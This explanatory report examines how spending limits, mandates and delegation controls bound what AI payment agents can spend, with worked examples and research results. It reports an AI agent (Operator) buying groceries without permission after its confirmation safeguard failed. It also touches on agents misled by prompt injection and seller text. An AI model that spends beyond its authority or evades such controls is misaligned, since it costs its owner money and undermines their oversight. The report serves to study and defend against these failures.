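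If the owner sets no transfer limit, a Circle wallet can move only 100 USDC a month, while Stripe's default for a new agent card is $500 a day. An owner who wants a different limit must set one per transaction, per day, per week and per month, and none may exceed the next in that order. An older copy of Circle's instructions uses 100 USDC per transaction, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. An agent spending as fast as these limits allow would reach the weekly limit on its fourth day and the monthly limit in its third week.

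Circle lets owners set a spending limit for all the Ethereum-compatible blockchains it supports or for just one, and applies the lower limit if both are set. Owners have to set up a separate list of allowed addresses on each blockchain. Circle confirms every policy change with a code sent by email, which is only useful if the agent cannot read that mailbox.

Fireblocks is designed for companies that run many agents. It recommends a separate vault for each agent or team, so that an attacker who takes over one agent cannot reach the others' money. For x402 payments, it suggests a per-transaction maximum of 1 USDC or less and an hourly or daily maximum that matches the agent's budget. A company can also require a person to approve large payments in the Fireblocks mobile app.

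The Fireblocks agent has no spending limit in its own code. By default, it checks that the vault holds enough money before it pays, which a developer could easily mistake for a budget. If the vault holds $300 and a seller quotes $290, the check passes, and only the policy rules at Fireblocks would stop the payment.

The AWS service AgentCore payments works with wallets from Coinbase or from Privy, which Stripe owns. The developer opens a payment session with an expiry time and, optionally, a maximum amount. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* explains that if a payment would take the session past its maximum, AWS rejects it before the wallet provider signs it. AWS also hides the developer's wallet credentials from the agent, which could otherwise use them to go straight to the wallet provider. The owner has to trust AWS to check the budget and the wallet provider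 to guard the key.

The example session in AWS's *Create a payment session* lasts 60 minutes and has a $100 budget. The agent could make 10,000 one-cent payments or a single $100 payment, because the only amount in AWS's *SessionLimits* is the maximum for the whole session. A failed signature does not count against the budget.

A session budget limits how much an agent can spend in one session, but not how many sessions it can have. If a program opens a new $100 session every hour, the agent can spend $800 in an eight-hour day. AWS offers developers an option that automatically creates or reuses a session with a default limit. On a long task, the developer has to check whether the agent gets a new budget each time a session expires. Developers using Coinbase's per-session limit have to check this too.

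### Delegation on the blockchain

An account owner can use a smart contract to let an agent spend from the account without moving money into a separate wallet. ERC-7710, an Ethereum standard, describes how a smart-contract account delegates authority to another address. A companion standard, ERC-7715, defines how an application requests such a permission from a wallet. MetaMask, a widely used wallet, supports x402 payments made with delegated authority.

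Until the owner adds conditions, called caveats, an ERC-7710 delegation lets an agent move any token, in any amount, to anyone, with no end date. When the agent tries to make a payment, a contract called the delegation manager runs each caveat's program before and after the transfer, and any of these programs can cancel the payment.

Suppose the owner wants to let the agent pay the translator up to $50 a week for 12 weeks. A periodic-transfer caveat limits the agent to transferring USDC, up to $50 a week. The agent could still send the money to anyone, so the owner adds a caveat that allows transfers only to the translator's address. A time caveat ends the authority after 12 weeks. If the owner forgets one of these caveats, the delegation doesn't restrict what that caveat would have covered, whereas Circle's wallet falls back on its default limit of 100 USDC.

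One caveat can also weaken another. In the software that You and colleagues examined, a recipient caveat fixes the first address in the agent's instruction. If the agent may only use the "transfer" instruction, this address is the payee. But if the owner's caveats also permit "approve", the agent can grant the translator an allowance, which the translator can then send anywhere.

As with any period budget, the agent can spend the full amount *p* in each of the *n* periods in which the delegation is valid, so the greatest total *A* is

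*A* = *p* × *n*.

For $50 a week over 12 weeks, *A* is $50 × 12 = $600. An owner who thinks of the delegation as "a $50 limit" underestimates the possible loss by a factor of twelve.

The agent can spend the full allowance even in a period that the delegation only partly covers. Suppose a weekly allowance of $50 resets every Monday, and the delegation starts on a Wednesday and lasts 84 days. The delegation covers part of the first week, eleven whole weeks and part of a thirteenth, so the agent can spend $650 in total.

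Without an end date, *n* keeps growing and the formula gives no upper bound. The same $50 a week allows $2,600 after 52 weeks and $13,000 after 260. The account's balance still limits the loss, but that balance may be large if the agent draws on the account where the owner keeps the shop's savings. An end date matters more here than for a prefunded wallet, which eventually runs out of money anyway.

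### A $300 wallet with a $50 daily cap

Suppose the owner gives the agent a prefunded wallet with $300 and sets the signing service to enforce a cap of $50 a day. Each day, the agent can spend up to $50 or the remaining balance, whichever is smaller. The table assumes that the agent makes many small payments, so it can spend up to the limit, and that nobody refills the wallet.

| Day | Balance at start | Agent tries to spend | Agent spends | Limit that binds |
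|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | $80 | $50 | Daily cap |
| 2 | $250 | $30 | $30 | Neither |
| 3 | $220 | $60 | $50 | Daily cap |
| 4 | $170 | $90 | $50 | Daily cap |
| 5 | $120 | $70 | $50 | Daily cap |
| 6 | $70 | $70 | $50 | Daily cap |
| 7 | $20 | $40 | $20 | Balance |
| 8 | $0 | $40 | $0 | Balance |

On day 6, the wallet held enough for everything the agent tried to buy, and only the cap limited its spending. On day 7, the agent ran out of money before reaching its daily cap. Spending $50 every day from the start would have emptied the wallet at the end of day 6. Over *d* days, the agent can spend at most the smaller of $300 and $50 × *d*.

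If the owner tops the wallet back up to $300 every Monday morning, the balance acts as a weekly budget. An agent that spends the full $50 allowed each day will run out on Saturday, so it spends $300 a week instead of the $350 that the daily cap alone would allow. Over ten weeks it could spend $3,000, even though the wallet never holds more than $300.

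## How can one budget hold across many merchants and several agents?

Anyone who sees a $70 payment can tell that it is below a $150 ceiling, but they need a record of the agent's earlier payments that month to tell whether it fits a $300 monthly budget.

A budget usually holds across many merchants if the agent pays with a single card. Stripe sees every authorisation on a card it issues, so apart from the short delays described earlier, it can add up an agent's spending at any number of merchants. This stops working when the owner's budget covers several cards or wallets, when each merchant checks the budget separately, or when the agent passes part of the money to other agents.

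### Five purchases of $70

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has an explicit rule for budgets. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a payment passes if its amount plus all earlier payments under the same mandate is no more than the budget. For a new payment *x*, earlier payments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and a budget *B*, the rule is

*x* + *a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *B*.

Whoever approves the payment must then add *x* to the total.

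PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries, starting with a $70 purchase. Suppose the agent spends $70 at each of five shops in one month, for a total of $350. A shop that knows only its own sales counts just $70 against the limit, so it accepts the payment. The table compares these separate checks with checks against one shared record.

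| Shop | Total in the shop's own record | Shop's own decision | Total in a shared record | Decision with a shared record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Accept | $0 | Accept; the total rises to $70 |
| Second | $0 | Accept | $70 | Accept; the total rises to $140 |
| Third | $0 | Accept | $140 | Accept; the total rises to $210 |
| Fourth | $0 | Accept | $210 | Accept; the total rises to $280 |
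| Fifth | $0 | Accept | $280 | Refuse, because the total would reach $350 |

When each shop checks payments separately, every payment passes and the agent spends $350. *Cross-Merchant Budget Enforcement*, a code sample written for AP2, reproduces this overspending with two merchants that each accept $60 under a $100 budget. The sample responds to issue 207 in AP2's public code repository, which describes the problem.

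The participants also have to count the same things. Dakota, a company whose platform lets businesses hold and send stablecoins, includes fees in its totals, so a $100 payment with a $10 developer fee uses $110 of the budget. If some participants left out such fees, they would disagree about how much the agent could still spend.

### Two requests at the same moment

A shared record can still fail if two shops read it at once. If the agent has spent $210 and then pays the fourth and fifth shops at the same time, each shop reads $210, calculates that its sale would bring the total to $280, and accepts. The agent has again spent $350 in total.

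To prevent this, the record has to check the budget and set the money aside in one step. The code sample does this with a budget authority, a program that both merchants call before they accept payment. When the fourth shop asks for $70, the authority places a hold on that amount, which leaves $20. The fifth shop's request then fails, even though the fourth shop hasn't collected its money yet. The fourth shop confirms the hold if its sale goes through and releases the hold if the sale fails. Each request also carries a unique key, as in Link, so a repeated request should not hold the money twice.

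Holds cause a problem when a shop never reports whether it collected the money. If the authority keeps the hold, the agent cannot use $70 that it may never have spent. If the authority releases the hold after ten minutes and the shop collects the money after twelve, the agent can exceed the budget. It is safer to keep the hold until someone finds out what happened, because the owner loses some flexibility but no money.

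Cycles, a budget tool for AI agents, reserves an amount before the agent acts and records the actual cost afterwards. Cycles says an add-on, Cycles AP2 Guard, applies this to AP2 payments and is meant to stop duplicate attempts and simultaneous checkouts. But Cycles does not sit between the agent and the seller, so the developer has to make sure the agent cannot pay without checking with Cycles first.

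Dakota also reserves money for payments the agent has scheduled but not yet made. It counts each payment against the period when it is due, so a payment scheduled for next month uses next month's budget.

### Open and closed mandates in AP2

AP2 divides the authority for a purchase into two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (the wallet or payment company that supplies the payment details), any card network involved, and the merchant's payment processor.

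Both kinds can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price, for a purchase the agent has not chosen yet, and a closed mandate covers one particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how they work together when the owner is away. The owner approves the open mandates on a screen that the AI model does not control. These mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. When the agent finds a suitable product, it signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The recipients check the signatures and compare the purchase with the owner's conditions.

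An open payment mandate can restrict the amount of each payment, the payees, the payment methods and the dates. If the agent may use the mandate more than once, a recurrence condition sets how often, from daily to annually or on demand, and can set a maximum number of uses. A budget condition then limits the total spent.

The budget does not reset with each recurring payment. If the owner allows 12 monthly payments and sets a $300 budget, the agent can spend $300 in total over the year. To set a $300 monthly budget for groceries, the owner would have to approve a new mandate every month that the agent can use on demand, with a $300 budget and an expiry date at the end of the month.

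AP2 also does not state the unit for budgets. It expresses payments in cents, so $199 appears as 19900, but its example budget of 1000.00 looks like dollars. If one program writes a $300 budget as 30000 and another reads that figure as dollars, the agent gets a budget of $30,000.

Shopping at several merchants is also awkward in the current version, 0.2, because an open payment mandate has to refer to an open checkout mandate. If that checkout mandate lists the products to buy, the agent cannot split the list between several checkouts. The owner could list permitted shops instead of products, but would then have less control over what the agent buys.

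AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. In one attack it considers, an agent uses the same open mandate for several purchases. AP2 requires ordinary code in the agent's software, outside the AI model, not to sign overlapping closed mandates until it receives proof that the recipient rejected the earlier one. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. AP2 doesn't explain how this rule fits with a recurring budget, under which the agent is supposed to pay again after a successful payment.

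### Verifiable Intent's three layers

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent addresses a similar problem with a chain of signed records. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced it on 5 March as a joint project with Google and said that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay in the following months. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a draft, version 0.1, with these layers:

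| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's identity, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the user's device | 1 year |
| 2 | The user's device | Either one exact purchase or the limits within which the agent may choose | 15 minutes for an exact purchase; 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
| 3 | The agent | The final payment details for the network and the final checkout details for the merchant | 5 minutes |

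If the user approves an exact purchase, the chain ends at layer 2. In Mastercard's example of a purchase the agent chooses, a user asks it to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop. The user's device signs those limits in layer 2, and the agent signs the purchase it chooses in layer 3. The network can then trace the payment back to the user through the signatures.

Layer 3's short lifetime guards against theft but does not limit the agent's total spending, because the agent can sign a new layer 3 for its next purchase. Each of the five grocery payments could have valid signatures and an acceptable amount. If layer 2 lasts 30 days, someone has to keep a record of earlier payments throughout that period.

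### Who keeps the running total

The agent could keep the total and report it to each merchant. This is simple, but a misled agent could report the wrong figure, which defeats the purpose of checking outside the agent.

Alternatively, the mandate could carry a list of purchases that each merchant adds to and signs. The signatures would prevent the agent from changing an entry, but not from leaving out recent ones. After four purchases, the agent could show the fifth merchant an older copy that lists only three. Two simultaneous purchases could also start from the same copy.

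An outside service, like the budget authority in the code sample, avoids both problems. The sample only simulates the authority inside one program, so it shows the logic but merchants can't connect to it. A real service would also have to stay online, because if it failed, merchants would have to refuse every purchase or risk overspending.

In many cases the credential provider could enforce the budget. AP2 already has it check the payment mandate, and if the agent uses the same provider at all five grocers, that provider sees all five payments. But AP2 does not give separate providers a common record, so if the owner lets the agent use a card from one provider and a stablecoin wallet from another, each may see only part of the spending.

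The card industry has started work on a shared record. In a draft framework published on 1 September 2026, EMVCo (2026) proposes "Intent Services", through which participants in a card payment could register, retrieve and update what a consumer has authorised. EMVCo, which announced its work on agent payments in November 2025, now concentrates on cases that continue over time, including recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. EMVCo presents the services as an addition to Verifiable Intent, which supplies the signed proof but gives participants no common place to look up what has happened since.

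EMVCo's announcement does not explain who would run the services or whether they would reserve money before a payment. Without reserving money, the services could still fail to catch two simultaneous purchases that together exceed the budget. They would also cover only card payments, so a budget that includes a stablecoin wallet would need an additional control.

Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* describes EMVCo's document as a draft of version 1.0. The public consultation closed on 30 September, and EMVCo does not appear to have published the results. As PYMNTS points out, nobody has to adopt the services, although EMVCo's role in existing card specifications gives the proposal some weight.

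### What a shared record reveals about the buyer

To enforce a budget, the service needs a shared record of only the mandate's identifier, the amount of each payment and the limit. The record doesn't need to include what the agent bought. But payment amounts and times can still reveal the owner's habits, and each request also shows which merchant sent it. A card issuer already has this information for its own card, but a service that covers all of the owner's cards and wallets would have more of it than any single issuer.

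Merchants should learn less about the owner's other purchases if an outside service tracks the budget, because each merchant only needs to know whether its own payment fits. If each merchant instead signed a list that travelled with the mandate, a photo library could see that the owner had just paid a translator, and how much.

The code sample also lets merchants look up the remaining budget. A registrar that knows the agent has $120 left could offer it a $119 package. Even if the figure were hidden, merchants could still work it out if they could place and release holds freely. A merchant could request $150 from a $300 budget, see whether the authority accepts, release any hold and try a higher or lower amount. With nine such requests, it could find the remaining budget to the nearest dollar. The service could prevent this by accepting a request only with a payment that the agent has signed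 for that exact amount.

AP2 already requires the agent to reveal only the conditions that a recipient needs to check the purchase, so a shop need not learn which other shops the owner allows. The screen where the owner approves the mandate can also insert decoy entries to hide how many conditions the agent withholds. Whoever checks the budget still has to see the limit and the running total.

### Changing a budget in the middle of the month

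Suppose an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly budget, and the owner raises the limit to $20,000. The agent should have $11,000 left. According to Dakota's *Amend a mandate*, customers used to be able to change a limit only by cancelling the mandate and creating a new one. Because Dakota counts spending separately for each mandate, the new one started from zero. Customers can now amend the existing mandate, and Dakota keeps the earlier spending in the total.

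| Change after $9,000 of spending | What the agent can still spend that month | Most it can spend that month in total |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the limit to $20,000 | $11,000 | $20,000 |
| Cancel the mandate and create one for $20,000 | $20,000 | $29,000 |
| Amend the limit to $8,000 | $0 | $9,000 |

In the last row, the agent cannot pay for anything until the next month, because it has already spent more than the new limit. This may surprise an owner who only wanted to reduce the agent's spending. In general, an agent that has spent *S* can still spend *L* − *S* under an amended limit *L*, or nothing if *S* is larger than *L*.

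AP2 also counts payments separately for each open mandate. An owner who replaces a $300 grocery mandate after $210 of spending should therefore set the new budget to $90 to keep the same total.

Dakota does not allow an amendment to change the length of the budget period, because that would change how past payments count. If a daily limit replaced a monthly one, it would be unclear which period the $9,000 belonged to. Dakota uses calendar months because a rolling window can block an ordinary monthly bill. A bill due on the 15th of each month is due on 15 February and 15 March, which are only 28 days apart in most years. If the budget covers only one such bill in any 30 days, the March payment fails.

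Adding a payee can also raise total possible spending, even if no limit changes. Dakota offers one budget for all payees together as well as a separate budget for each payee. If each payee has a monthly budget of $10,000, three payees can receive up to $30,000 a month, and a fourth raises that to $40,000. Dakota therefore accepts a new payee only if the mandate also has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments.

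### Agents that hire other agents

Suppose the shop owner gives a lead agent $100 for a small update to the website. The lead agent hires three sub-agents, one each for photographs, translation and hosting, and allows each to spend up to $50. Each sub-agent's limit is lower than the lead agent's, but together they can spend $150.

The problem grows if each sub-agent hires three more agents and gives each a $25 limit, because those nine agents can spend $225 between them. Each new level halves the individual limits but raises the possible total by half.

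The lead agent can prevent this by dividing the budget instead of copying it. If it spends *s* itself and gives its sub-agents *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, the budget *B* holds when

*s* + *R*₁ + … + *R*ₖ ≤ *B*.

The lead agent could, for example, keep $10 for itself and give its sub-agents $40, $30 and $20. The sub-agent with $40 could then give $25 to one helper and $15 to another. As long as every agent follows the rule, none of these groups can spend more than its share, so the whole project stays within $100.

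A sub-agent that finishes its work after spending $22 of its $40 can return the other $18. The lead agent should reuse that money only once the sub-agent can no longer spend it. If the lead agent loses contact with the sub-agent, it has to assume all $40 may be gone. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes an accounting method that covers such interruptions, including those that leave a payment's outcome uncertain.

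The sub-agents could also keep their $50 limits and share a $100 budget, with one record that reserves money before each payment. If the first spends $50 and the second $45, the third has $5 left. This lets the agents use money where they need it, but one of them can leave too little for the others.

### Four proposals for dividing authority

Researchers have proposed several ways for one agent to pass limited authority to another, but only some of them add up what several sub-agents spend.

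*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a signed token that each agent can narrow before passing it on. In one example, the budget falls from $5 to 50 cents and then to 10 cents. A sub-agent cannot raise its own limit without invalidating the token. But each figure is a ceiling for one token, not a running balance. The service that checks the token does not add up payments, and Prakash leaves that to the software that runs the agents.

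In a test, Prakash's implementation rejected all 600 attacks of six types, including attempts to use a tool without permission, forge a token and delegate too many times. None of the attacks involved several sub-agents that each stayed within their own limit, so the result doesn't show that the system would prevent sub-agents from together spending $150 from a $100 budget.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes that a gateway between the agents and their tools keep a record in which a sub-agent inherits what its parent has already used. The paper's proof concerns a measure of possible damage, but the accounting would work the same way for money. If the lead agent has spent $30 and gives a sub-agent a $50 ceiling, the sub-agent starts with $30 counted against it and can spend $20.

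The proof covers a single chain from parent to child and shows that the child never has more room to spend than the parent. When three sub-agents work at the same time, their total spending stays within the budget only if they share one record and the gateway reserves money for each request before it considers the next. The record also ends with the session, so the budget could reset with each new session, as it can at AWS. In Muruaga's tests, the system allowed an attack that split its steps between sessions.

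*Agent Contracts* requires that sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than the parent's. It also covers sub-agents that hire others and lets agents return unused budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* reports no violations in a test with three agents and 50 topics. This is encouraging for the bookkeeping, but the test was small and did not show how well the rule works with payments to outside merchants.

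*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) combines signed mandates with cumulative limits and lets agents issue narrower mandates to others. The system is still under construction, and Racioppi lists how cumulative limits relate to delegation as an open design question.

| Proposal | What it checks | Can three sub-agents with $50 each spend $150 of a $100 budget? |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | Each token's ceiling | Yes, unless other software adds up their spending |
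| Bounded Agents | Spending recorded during a session | No, if all three share one record that reserves money first |
| Agent Contracts | The sum of the allocations | No; the lead agent cannot allocate the third $50 |
| Mandato | Narrower mandates and cumulative limits | Undecided |

The payment standards have not settled this question either. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between shopping agents, and the chain in Verifiable Intent runs from the credential provider through the user to the agent that pays.

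For now, the owner can divide the money in advance. If the owner puts $40, $30 and $20 in three prefunded wallets and keeps $10 for the lead agent, the division holds automatically, because the same dollar cannot be in two wallets. Three cards that draw on the owner's account share the same money, so the owner has to give them lifetime limits that add up to $90.

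## How can an agent's authority be withdrawn, and what can a limit fail to stop?

Suppose one of the sub-agents keeps paying for translations the shop doesn't need, and the owner wants to stop it before it spends the rest of its $30. The owner can let the agent's authority expire, have the issuer revoke its card or token, or cancel a permission on the blockchain. None of these recovers money that a payee has already received.

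### Expiry, revocation and cancellation

Expiry works even if nobody notices a problem, because someone chose the end date when creating the credential. But that date can limit different things. With x402's usual signed transfer, the stablecoin's contract rejects the transfer after the deadline. Some other blockchain permissions must be presented by a deadline but set none for the withdrawals that follow.

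Revocation requires someone to act. Once the company that runs an agent revokes a Shared Payment Token, the seller cannot create a payment with it, according to Stripe's guide. The guide does not cover what happens to a payment the seller has created but not completed. Once a payment is complete, the customer needs a refund to get the money back, and a refund may not end the access or account the agent bought. Freezing a Stripe card does not stop a payment Stripe has already approved.

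On a blockchain, the account's owner has to send a cancellation, which takes effect once the blockchain includes it. Setting an allowance to zero ends that allowance, but the wallet may also have signed a message that lets whoever holds it create an allowance later, and that message stays valid. To cancel the message, the owner has to use up its serial number, for example by submitting a new message with the same number and an amount of zero.

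*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested cancellation under 12 payment arrangements, and none of its 3,600 attempts to collect a payment after a cancellation succeeded. But in the study's sample of real USDC payments, the median authorisation had only 296 seconds left when someone collected it, which fits x402's default of five minutes. Most of these authorisations would expire before an owner noticed anything wrong and could cancel. Cancellation matters more for the 0.6% that had over 30 days left.

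| How authority ends | Who can act | When it takes effect | Payments already authorised | Payments already settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody has to | On the date set in advance | Depends on what the deadline covers | Stand |
| Revocation of a card or token | The business that issued the card, or the company running the agent | Once the issuer blocks new payments | An approved card payment can still go through; Stripe's token guide is silent | Stand, unless a refund or dispute succeeds |
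| Cancellation on the blockchain | The account's owner | Once the blockchain includes it | Go through if the blockchain includes them first | Stand, unless the payee returns the money |

An agent whose authority can be revoked still needs a limit, because it can keep spending until someone notices and cancels. If it spends *r* dollars an hour and cancellation takes effect after *h* hours, the loss can reach the smaller of *r* × *h* and the amount left under the limit. The looping agent described earlier spends $360 an hour. If the owner needs two hours to notice and cancel, the loss without a limit is $720, whereas a $300 wallet would run out after 50 minutes.

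### A $25 coffee payment that stays open

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* describes a buyer who lets an agent pay a coffee shop at most $25 in USDC by Friday. The agent asks the buyer's wallet to sign a "permit", a message that creates an allowance for the shop. The wallet displays the shop's address, 25 USDC, the blockchain and Friday's date, all of which match the buyer's instructions.

The Friday deadline only limits when someone can submit the permit. If the shop submits it on Thursday, the resulting allowance has no end date. The permit also lets the shop withdraw the money but does not restrict where the money goes. Someone who steals the shop's key a month later could therefore send the buyer's $25 to any address.

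The amount limit still works, since nobody can withdraw more than $25 under this permit. But the buyer meant to authorise only one payment to one shop by Friday. You et al. suggest that a wallet should display "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever".

In one test, the buyer's authority lasted 46.4 hours and the permit's deadline came earlier. But a program submitted the permit immediately, waited, and moved $285.09 in test money to an attacker's address 31.9 days after the wallet had signed.

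### How well wallets' checks catch this

You et al. generated 2,130 signed objects in 13 families to test how often such permissions pass ordinary checks. The families included direct transfers, allowances, x402 payments and ERC-7710 delegations. Some objects matched the buyer's terms, while others contained a mistake, such as a look-alike address or an amount in cents that the software had read as dollars.

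The researchers then ran 62,979 programs against these objects on a local test blockchain. The programs submitted payments late, repeated them or tried to redirect the money, and about two thirds chose their steps at random. The programs moved money outside the buyer's terms with 1,680 of the objects but not with the other 450.

| Check before signing | Violating objects accepted, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|
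| Simulate the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulate it and look for leftover allowances | 630 |
| Compare the displayed details and expiry with the buyer's terms | 295 |
| Allow only approved addresses, with the right amount and currency | 646 |
| Both of the previous two checks | 265 |
| Closure, the researchers' own checker | 0 |

Simulation misses the coffee permit because signing it moves no money at first, and comparing the details misses it because they are all correct. Of the 265 objects that passed both common checks, 90 had this kind of problem. Another 90 became valid too early and 55 missed a limit by a tiny margin, and these would do less harm. The remaining 30 were pairs of signatures that authorised the same payment twice, which can happen when an agent retries.

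x402's standard verification applied to 780 of the violating objects. It accepted 120 when the researchers gave it the buyer's terms, but 690 when it used terms that the seller had written. This puts numbers on the facilitator problem described earlier.

Closure calculates what the contracts would let anyone do with a signed object: who could receive the money, the largest possible total, and the dates on which the money could move. The wallet refuses to sign if any of these falls outside the buyer's terms or if the object relies on unknown contract code. Closure rejected all 1,680 violating objects and accepted the other 450, with a median decision time of at most 12 microseconds in every family. The check on approved addresses wrongly rejected 108 of those 450.

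You et al. also prove that a signed object can hold a payment to the buyer's chosen payee, budget and deadline only if it fixes the recipient, caps the total and limits when the money can move. Coffee-style permits cannot meet these conditions, whatever amount and date the buyer enters, so a wallet has to refuse such permits. x402's usual transfers can meet the conditions.

The researchers built both the checker and most of the tests, so the perfect score may partly reflect shared assumptions. When the checker and the tests disagreed during development, the researchers always traced the error to the test software and never changed the checker to match the tests. They also used a tool that composes its own attacks, which found a violation in 49 of the 56 violating objects in a sample and none in any object that Closure accepted. This makes a large blind spot less likely, but the tool reused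 some of the researchers' test code.

The study generated its objects instead of collecting them from real wallets, so 265 out of 1,680 is not an estimate of how often agents sign such permissions. It also excludes card payments and stolen wallet keys, and assumes the wallet already has an accurate copy of the buyer's terms.

Closure worked in two trial checkouts with x402's own software, where the buyer had authorised $25 for one shop. The $25 purchases went through, and Closure refused requests to pay a different shop. In one checkout it also refused $26 for the approved shop, although the software's limit was $40 and the buyer had $75 left.

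### Who can collect a signed payment

*Signed but Unbound* examines which of the buyer's terms the token's contract enforces once a signature leaves the wallet. You et al. call the difference between the buyer's terms and what the signature permits the "authority gap". They tried nine kinds of violation on each of the 12 arrangements, using code copied from contracts in use on Base.

They ran 106 of the 108 combinations with 300 randomly generated purchases each, or 31,800 trials in total, and every trial matched their prediction. They acknowledge that this amounts to 106 separate tests, because all 300 trials of a combination gave the same result. The table shows what an attacker could do under four of the arrangements.

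| Arrangement | Send the money elsewhere | Collect after the deadline | Submit the payment in someone else's place | Use it for another order at the same price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for the exact amount | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coffee-style permit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| x402's usual transfer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MandateLock, the researchers' contract | No | No | No | No |

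Anyone who obtains a signed x402 transfer can submit it, but the signed amount still goes to the named payee. An attacker could submit it before the facilitator does, so that the seller sees a failed settlement even though the buyer has paid for the request. The attacker could also delay the payment until just before it expires, or present one payment for two orders at the same price.

To find out how common this arrangement is, the study sampled 26,653 USDC authorisations that someone had collected on Base between 4 May and 16 November 2026. Of these, 98.7% had followed a path open to anyone holding the signature. The median payment was about half a cent. In a subset of 2,674 authorisations, 40.1% overlapped with another that had the same buyer, seller and amount. A seller could not tell such payments apart by checking only the payee and amount, but could do so by recording which signature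 belongs to which request. The study did not look for actual misuse.

You et al. propose two repairs. First, the buyer's wallet can derive the payment's serial number from the terms of the order. The seller can calculate the same number from its own quote, so a payment for one order can no longer be used for another. Second, the wallet can pay a contract instead of the seller. The contract checks who submitted the payment and whether the dates are right, then forwards the exact amount to the seller.

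MandateLock combines both repairs. In a test of 12,000 attempted payments, it rejected all 10,800 with altered terms. Of the other 1,200, it accepted only the 233 that the right party had submitted at the right time. Settling a payment costs $0.00090 with MandateLock, compared with $0.00072 for x402's usual transfer. For the median payment, this raises the settlement cost from 13% to 16% of the amount paid. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol already offers similar protection and supports refunds, but it accounted for only 0.5% of the sample.

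This protection makes the payment harder for a person to check. When the researchers tried MandateLock with MetaMask, the approval screen showed the contract's address but not the shop's name. They recommend that wallets verify the order terms behind the serial number and show the shop, amount and order, but the buyer would then have to trust the wallet to do this correctly. MandateLock also covers only single payments of a fixed amount, so it would not help with a monthly budget or an "upto" payment.

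Both papers find that a permit's deadline does not limit later withdrawals, and that a mandate protects the buyer only to the extent that the wallet's signature covers its terms. They seem to disagree about x402's usual transfer, which Closure can accept but *Signed but Unbound* finds incomplete, because *Signed but Unbound* also counts the order and the party that submits the payment among the buyer's terms. The same four researchers wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

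### The wrong purchase within the limit

A wallet could enforce all of the owner's terms and still pay for something the owner did not want. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent finds a cheaper quote from a different seller, paying that seller would be within the card's limit but outside the approval.

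Suppose the shop owner approves a $240 renewal with the current hosting company, but the agent moves the website to another host for $180. The per-transaction ceiling, the monthly budget and a rule restricting the card to hosting companies would all allow the payment. The owner may have chosen the current host for its backups or its support, which the agent did not take into account. A list of approved payees would block this purchase, but the agent could still buy the wrong plan from the current host.

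Companies often have people check payments. PYMNTS reports that 57% of surveyed chief financial officers require two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. If a company applies that rule to bank transfers but not to card purchases, an agent could avoid it by paying with a card, without breaking any limit.

Earlier research cited by You and colleagues has shown that sellers' text can steer agents towards purchases that are still validly signed. Transaction records may help settle a later dispute, including one over who has to pay. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that AP2's records can show what information each participant received but do not help when the agent buys something the user did not approve.

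Sometimes an agent has no authority to buy anything. In February 2025, the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. In Fowler's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Operator had access to grocery delivery accounts and ordered a carton without permission. According to the database, the order cost $31.43, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard requiring users to confirm purchases had failed. Most spending limits would have allowed such a small payment, but Operator only needed to compare prices, so its limit should have been zero.

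### Larger losses and missing limits

The best-documented large loss involves an agent called Lobstar Wilde. Its owner, writing as pashpashpash, describes the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The owner had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 and let it spend the money as it liked. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply, or 52 million tokens. The agent began giving small amounts of these tokens to people who asked for money online.

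After a software crash, the owner had to start a new session, and the agent lost its record of the 52 million tokens. It then bought about $300 worth of the same token for someone who had asked for help. When it checked the balance, it mistook all the tokens in the wallet for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

The owner valued the tokens at roughly $450,000, while the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts them at $441,000. Both figures probably overstate what the owner could have sold the tokens for. SolanaFloor reported that the recipient sold them all for only about $40,000.

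The owner does not mention any transfer limit. The $50,000 deposit did not cap the loss, because other people could add funds to the wallet. A per-transaction ceiling of $500 would have allowed the intended gift and blocked the mistaken one, provided it covered every token in the wallet. A ceiling on stablecoin payments alone would not have blocked the mistaken gift.

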